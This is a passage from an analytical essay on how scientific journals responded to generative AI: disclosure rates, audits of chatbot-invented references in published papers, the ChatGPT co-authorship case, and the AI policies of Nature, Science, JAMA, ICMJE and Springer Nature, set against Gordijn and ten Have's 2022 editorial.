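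However, He and Bu cannot show that the policies failed. They did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too recent to affect the papers. They could not separate permitted polishing from text that an LLM had written outright. They searched only the published papers, but a few journals ask for the disclosure in a cover letter or submission form. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) points out that He and Bu also do not establish that policies caused the small rise in disclosure.

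Asking authors at submission seems to work somewhat better. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) examined 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 BMJ Group journals that required disclosure. Authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of the manuscripts. That is far more than 0.1%, though the studies cover different journals and different uses of AI. It is also far below the 28% to 76% that earlier studies had suggested.

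Authors have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that people rate a manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they learn that AI helped to write it. He and Bu describe authors' reluctance to disclose as caution. Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, judges it more harshly in Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*: "I would describe it as a lie." But Glynn also blames publishers for exempting "light editing" without making clear what that covers.

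### Invented references in print

Invented references are better evidence that journal policies failed than AI-assisted wording is, because no journal permits them and anyone can check whether an article exists. The best direct count comes from an audit that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They used an automated system to check 97.1 million references in biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. The system compared each reference with the record for its DOI or PubMed number, then searched four databases for any title that did not match.

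The team found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, according to a news release from the University of Eastern Finland, where one team member works. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives a rate of one in 458 for 2025 and one in 277 for the first seven weeks of 2026. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit, although some were only weeks old.

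The audit's count of 4,046 invented references could be too high or too low. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gives the system's precision as 91%, so a few hundred of those references may be genuine. But the team did not measure how many invented references the system missed, and Practical Neurology notes that the team excluded references without an identifier. The team also could not tell whether a chatbot, a paper mill or a dishonest author was responsible.

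Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method and got much higher numbers. They searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references and calculated how far the share of missing titles had risen above its level before ChatGPT. From this they estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025 across three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. Their estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone was 8,140, about twice what Topaz's team found there in over three years. Much of the difference probably comes from references without identifiers. But Zhao and colleagues estimate a total and do not establish that any particular reference is false.

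They also tested enforcement by checking the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had contained untraceable references. They estimate that 85.3% of the invented references were still there, although editors, reviewers and copy-editors had all had a chance to remove them.

Conferences have the same problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Invented references are still rare in computing education, but *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that the number at one conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

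### Carelessness or misconduct?

Editors agree that invented references are wrong but disagree about what to do about them. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argue that authors are responsible for the whole paper and that journals should retract any paper with a fabricated reference. David Resnik, a research integrity specialist at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the right response depends on how far the reference supports the results. Topaz similarly prefers a correction when one or two invented references are incidental to the main findings. In the audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two, and Topaz thinks many of these are honest mistakes. But the team did not separate incidental references from those that a paper's conclusions depend on, an objection raised by Mohammad Hosseini, who studies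 research integrity at Northwestern University.

The older rules do not settle whether citing invented references through carelessness is misconduct. Definitions of research misconduct generally distinguish deception from honest error, and for that reason PLOS, a large open-access publisher, does not automatically treat invented references as misconduct. An author who pastes in a chatbot's bibliography without reading it has not set out to deceive anyone, but has claimed to rely on articles that do not exist. Calling that an honest error seems too generous. A journal can require a correction whatever the author intended, but it needs to decide in advance when carelessness is bad enough for a retraction.

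### Would new rules have worked better?

Gordijn and ten Have can point out that the old rules covered most of these wrongs. An author who invents data or cites a nonexistent article breaks rules that predate ChatGPT. They also qualified their claim with "probably" and asked for a review. New rules need reviewing too. The *American Journal of Political Science* introduced AI rules in 2025 and had updated them by April 2026 (Reiter and Berinsky 2026, *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors*). The results in He and Bu also support Gordijn and ten Have, since a journal that relied on its old policy seems to have lost little by it.

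Even if the new policies worked badly, the old ones may still have been inadequate. They did not cover whether authors could use a chatbot or had to mention using one, and most leading journals decided that their policies needed to. The thousands of invented references still in print also suggest that many journals did not notice when their policies needed adjusting.

Researchers still disagree about whether academia's existing mechanisms are enough. At a workshop in Lucca in April 2026, participants debated a motion that the benefits of generative AI in research outweigh its risks and that existing self-regulation is sufficient. They favoured the motion 10–6 before the debate and 9–8 after it. Castellacci and colleagues report that those who changed their minds still accepted the benefits but no longer thought self-regulation was sufficient. The group was small and unrepresentative, made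 up mostly of economists and innovation scholars.

Journals needed checks for invented references more than another prohibition. Topaz and colleagues recommend that publishers verify references automatically before peer review, but the software is not yet good enough to use alone. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five tools on 104 references, 33 of them faulty. The most sensitive, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. HalluCiteChecker raised 20 false alarms and missed 15 faulty references. Someone therefore has to look up whatever the software flags. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it is investing in specialist staff as well as technology, and sends manuscripts with doubtful references back to their authors.

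## How other journals responded, and what Gordijn signed later

Gordijn and ten Have wrote their editorial in December 2022, when hardly any journal had taken a position on ChatGPT. Over the next few weeks, editors at several leading journals decided they needed new rules. They agreed that a chatbot could not be an author but disagreed on whether authors could use its text. Gordijn addressed both questions in the joint editors' statement of October 2023.

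### ChatGPT as a co-author

The Elsevier journal *Nurse Education in Practice* put the editorial *Open artificial intelligence platforms in nursing education* (2023) online on 16 December 2022, three days before Gordijn and ten Have entered the prompts they quote. It was credited to Siobhan O'Connor of the University of Manchester and ChatGPT, but its PubMed entry now lists only O'Connor. Nature's *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers* (2023) counted at least four articles that credited the chatbot as a co-author.

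The journal published O'Connor's corrigendum (2023) on 6 February. According to the text reproduced in iLovePhD's *Correction*, O'Connor had learned that ChatGPT did not qualify for authorship under the journal's guide for authors and Elsevier's ethics policies. The journal removed ChatGPT from the author list and acknowledged its "substantial contribution to the writing of the paper". O'Connor, who had reviewed and edited the text, took full responsibility for it.

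Elsevier objected that authorship carries responsibilities that only humans can take on. The correction did not deny that ChatGPT had done much of the work, and a substantial contribution is normally one of the criteria for authorship.

The case counts somewhat against Gordijn and ten Have's confidence in existing policies. Whatever rules the journal had in December did not keep ChatGPT off the author list, and Elsevier had revised its authorship policy by late January, before the correction appeared. However, readers knew from O'Connor's byline that a chatbot had helped write the piece, whereas with most papers now they don't know whether one helped.

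### New rules at *Nature*, *Science* and *JAMA*

On 24 January 2023, *Nature* announced two rules that also applied to Springer Nature's other journals. As The Newsmen reports, no LLM could be a credited author, because an AI tool cannot take the responsibility for the work that authorship requires. Researchers who used an LLM should document it in the methods or acknowledgements, or elsewhere if the paper had neither. (The Independent's account, *Scientific journals ban ChatGPT use by researchers to author studies* (Sankaran, 2023), accidentally omits the "no" and so reports the opposite of the first rule.) Springer Nature publishes *Medicine, Health Care and Philosophy*, so the rules applied to Gordijn and ten Have's own journal about a month after they wrote that most journals could probably manage without new rules.

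*Science* was stricter. Its editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, wrote in the editorial "ChatGPT is fun, but not an author" that authors could not use text, figures or images generated by AI tools. Breaking the rule would be scientific misconduct, on a par with plagiarism or altered images. Sankaran reports that Thorp made an exception for data sets that researchers deliberately generate with AI as part of a study.

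*JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, published its policy at the end of January. Healthcare Economist's *JAMA on whether AI can be included as a co-author on publications* (2023) quotes the main rule, that "nonhuman artificial intelligence" does not qualify for authorship. Authors could use such tools to create content or help with writing, but they had to take responsibility for the result, describe the content concerned, and give the tool's name, version and manufacturer.

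| Journal | Can AI be an author? | Can authors use its text? | Are new rules needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Medicine, Health Care and Philosophy* (written December 2022) | Not discussed | Suggested for a first draft | Probably not, but editors should check |
| *Nurse Education in Practice* (December 2022, corrected February 2023) | Yes, then no | Yes, with acknowledgement | Not discussed in the correction |
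| *Nature* (January 2023) | No | Yes, if documented | Yes |
| *Science* (January 2023) | No | No | Yes |
| *JAMA* (January 2023) | No | Yes, if reported in detail | Yes |

*JAMA* reached a different answer from Gordijn and ten Have, although its editor-in-chief, Kirsten Bibbins-Domingo, saw the technology much as they did. In an interview that Zarefsky reports in *ChatGPT shouldn't be listed as JAMA author—and ChatGPT agrees*, she said "It's like any other tool" and that authors who use a tool should tell the journal. That is close to the evolutionary view, but it comes with a new disclosure rule, so thinking of ChatGPT as one more tool does not settle whether the old policies are enough.

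*Science* was also unusual in banning AI-generated content. Purdy examined a set of publishers' policies in *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements* and found that all the others allowed it if authors cited it appropriately.

### The complaint about authorship

Staiman (2023), in *Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT*, argued in March that publishers had concentrated on the wrong problem. In Staiman's view, few researchers wanted to share credit with a chatbot, but they did want to know whether they could use one to review literature, analyse results or draft an abstract. Most publishers had written a line or two about such uses, if anything. Staiman praised the American Chemical Society as an exception because one of its journals, *ACS Nano*, had published detailed guidance.

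Staiman runs a company that helps academics prepare manuscripts, often in English as an additional language, and much of the argument concerns these authors. A chatbot can give them some of the help that wealthier colleagues pay for, and a ban takes it away. Staiman also expected bans to fail. Microsoft was about to build the technology into Word, so a ban on ChatGPT might soon mean a ban on word processors. Many researchers had already tried ChatGPT, and some would break the rule because they hadn't read it. Others might stop telling editors that they had used it.

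The complaint hardly applies to Gordijn and ten Have, who discuss the everyday uses and ignore authorship. But they give authors no instructions about those uses, so Staiman's readers would have been just as puzzled after reading the editorial. Staiman also concedes that stricter rules may be justified in fields where writing is an essential part of the research. This matters for a philosophy journal, because philosophers often work out an argument by writing it down.

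### Why a chatbot cannot be an author

*Editors' statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies* (Kaebnick, Magnus and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest treatment of authorship that Gordijn has co-written. It came out in *Medicine, Health Care and Philosophy* on 20 October 2023, and other journals published it at the same time. It has nine authors, and six more editors signed it. The fifteen represent journals such as the *Hastings Center Report*, *Bioethics* and the *American Journal of Bioethics*. Ten Have is neither an author nor a signatory, and the statement gives no reason.

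Its argument against AI authorship has four premises, the last of which the editors leave unstated:

1. Authors must be accountable for what they write.
2. Accountability includes moral responsibility.
3. Only persons can be morally responsible.
4. A generative AI tool is not a person.

It follows that a generative AI tool cannot be an author, even if the revolutionary view turned out to be right and LLMs wrote excellent papers. Kaebnick and colleagues grant that AI may have other aspects of accountability, such as being able to explain how an article came about. They think it lacks only moral accountability, but lacking that is enough to rule out authorship.

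Staiman had already questioned the first premise. The World Association of Medical Editors excludes chatbots from authorship because they cannot approve the final version of a paper or answer for all aspects of it. Staiman points out that many human co-authors, such as students, don't do so either. This is a fair description of how people hand out authorship, but it is a better reason to apply the rule to humans than to drop it. If a student's data turn out to be wrong, an editor can at least ask the student what happened. A reader who commented on Staiman's article also noted that authors vouch for the originality of their work and indemnify the journal against damages, which a program cannot do.

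Kaebnick and colleagues raise a deeper objection to their own argument, which is that it may seem to settle the matter "by sheer stipulation". They allow that AI might one day produce content as good as a human author's, but exclude it by declaring that only members of the moral community can be authors. Someone who cares only about the quality of papers could ask why the journal should insist on that.

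The editors reply that their journals exist to produce publishable papers and also to sustain a community of people who think responsibly about ethical and social issues in health care and the biological sciences. Reserving authorship for people who can take part in that community serves the second purpose, so the stipulation is not arbitrary.

This is a good answer for a bioethics journal, but less obviously so for a crystallography journal, whose readers mainly want the measurements to be right, though they too need someone to contact about an error. The reply also implies more than the editors conclude from it. Keeping chatbots off the author list cannot stop a scholar from signing a paper that a chatbot thought up and wrote. By accepting responsibility for the paper, the scholar can satisfy the authorship rule while contributing very little thinking to the community.

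### The other recommendations

The joint editors' statement makes five recommendations. The first is that nobody should list AI tools as authors, and the other four concern disclosure, peer review, the choice of reviewers, and editing.

Authors should be transparent about their use of generative AI, and editors should have tools and strategies for ensuring that they are. A disclosure should describe how the author used AI and identify the content it generated. The advice for borderline cases is "when in doubt, disclose". Kaebnick and colleagues give four reasons:

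- Readers and reviewers need to be on guard against errors, especially false citations.
- They may need to know where a paper's ideas came from in order to judge possible bias, just as they need to know which software produced a statistical analysis.
- An author could train a model on a living colleague's work and produce a paper in that colleague's manner. This could harm the colleague and damage trust among scholars even if no sentence were copied.
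- The public cannot properly debate how scholars should use AI unless it knows how they are using it.

The example of the living colleague is more troubling than the editorial's playful, harmless imitation of Thomas Friedman, because it involves publishing a philosopher's next argument before the philosopher does.

The editors recommended that nobody rely solely on AI to peer review a paper. They thought the tools of 2023 were not good enough, but their main reason was again that reviewing helps sustain the community of scholars. They accepted more limited uses. For example, an editor might ask an AI tool whether anyone has published a paper's central argument before, much as editors already check for copied passages. They expected publishers to push for automated reviewing because it is quick, and urged them to leave the final decision to humans.

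Editors should also keep final responsibility for choosing reviewers. Software already suggests names and screens out conflicts of interest, but Kaebnick and colleagues want a person who is morally responsible for the journal's content to answer for each decision. Under the last recommendation, copy-editors may use AI to improve the style or format the references, but human authors and editors remain responsible for the final text.

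The editors knew of no earlier position statement that discussed the importance of keeping human reviewers or of having editors make the final choice of reviewers.

### Did Gordijn's position change?

Gordijn's position became more specific. The editorial proposed no rules, but about nine months later Gordijn signed five recommendations, including that authors disclose their use of chatbots. This fits poorly with the earlier view that most journals' policies were probably robust enough, since few journals can have had a rule on disclosing chatbots before useful ones existed.

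But Gordijn and ten Have had also said that journals should adjust their policies when necessary, so Gordijn could sign the statement without contradicting the editorial. The statement does not withdraw the editorial's verdict or even mention it. Its nine authors presumably had to compromise, so it may not reflect exactly what any one of them thought.

Both texts show a reluctance to write detailed rules. In the editorial, Gordijn and ten Have held back because they thought existing policies would probably be enough. By October, Kaebnick and colleagues suspected that AI had too many uses, and was changing too fast, for detailed policies to work. They thought that "evolving professional norms", developed through wider public discussion, might be the best way forward. Between the two texts, then, Gordijn's practical advice changed more than the general attitude to regulation.

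The editors also criticise the ban at *Science* as too broad and perhaps impossible to enforce. The first objection is convincing, because the ban would stop an author from using a chatbot to tidy up a clumsy sentence. The second also applies to their own recommendation, because few authors disclose their use of AI. Still, unlike a ban, a disclosure rule lets honest authors use the tool if they add a sentence or two saying so.

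### The rules in 2025 and 2026

*Science* lifted its ban on 16 November 2023, four weeks after the joint editors' statement. Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023) reports that authors could now use AI-written text if they acknowledged it and supplied the full prompt and the version of the tool. AI-generated images still needed the editors' explicit permission, and reviewers could not use AI at all because doing so might breach confidentiality. Thorp and the executive editor, Valda Vinson, attributed the new advice to policy changes at several editors' organisations. They explained that they had adopted the ban while waiting to see what the scientific community would accept.

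*Science* has since loosened its rules for small tasks. Simanaitis (2026), in *Resisting A.I. Slop*, quotes an editorial of 1 January 2026 in which Thorp writes that authors need not disclose using an LLM to make text clearer or to help gather references. They must disclose using one for drafting, and they still cannot use AI to create figures. The exemption for references is odd, given how many invented ones have been published, though authors remain responsible for every reference they cite.

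The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has in effect answered yes to Gordijn and ten Have's question by moving towards more rules. ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI in January. According to ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, every journal should have an AI policy and tell its editors, reviewers and authors about it. Anyone who uses AI should disclose which tool they used and why. Editors and reviewers should not upload a manuscript to a system that may not keep it confidential, unless the authors explicitly agree. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* adds that failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances.

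Publishers have also begun to sort the uses of AI into types. In September 2025 the STM Association, an industry body, published *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025) as a framework for publishers writing their own policies. *JAMA* and its sister journals updated their guidance in August 2026 with a table of acceptable and unacceptable uses. NISO (2026) quotes their reminder that authors are responsible for accuracy whether or not they used AI.

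Springer Nature's current framework matters most for *Medicine, Health Care and Philosophy*. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) divides uses by risk:

- **Green** uses, such as polishing language or stress-testing a research question, are permitted because they do not add new intellectual content.
- **Amber** uses, such as drafting explanatory summaries or comparing results with the literature, may influence an author's judgment. Authors must check the output and disclose what they did.
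- **Red** uses are forbidden. They include fabricating data or citations, delegating peer review to an LLM, and using one for core research reasoning without disclosing it.

The uses that Gordijn and ten Have suggested would now fall at different levels. Brainstorming about a research question looks green. A very first draft is probably amber, but it would be red if the chatbot supplied the central argument and the author didn't disclose it. For a philosophy paper, it may be hard to tell amber from red.

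Springer Nature has already reversed its rule on declaring AI-assisted copy-editing. Authors did not have to declare it under an earlier version of the publisher's policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, but now they should, according to *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*. *Science* moved the other way on much the same point, so an author who follows one publisher's rule may break another's. The framework rates "extensive copy editing" amber and polishing green, but does not define where one becomes the other. Kaebnick and colleagues expected this kind of trouble from detailed policies.

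The framework also gives Gordijn and ten Have some support. It sets new rules for what people may do with AI, but Springer Nature still handles AI-related concerns, including breaches of those rules, through its existing processes for research integrity and ethics.

### How later work cites the editorial

Scholars seem to cite the editorial briefly and without arguing with it. Kaebnick and colleagues cite it once, together with two other papers, on how authors might use generative AI, such as to summarise literature and produce drafts. They do not use its distinction between evolution and revolution. Elsewhere it appears in reference lists among other early reactions to ChatGPT. Nobody appears to have published a sustained critique of it, perhaps because its two pages of "preliminary thoughts" contain little to criticise.
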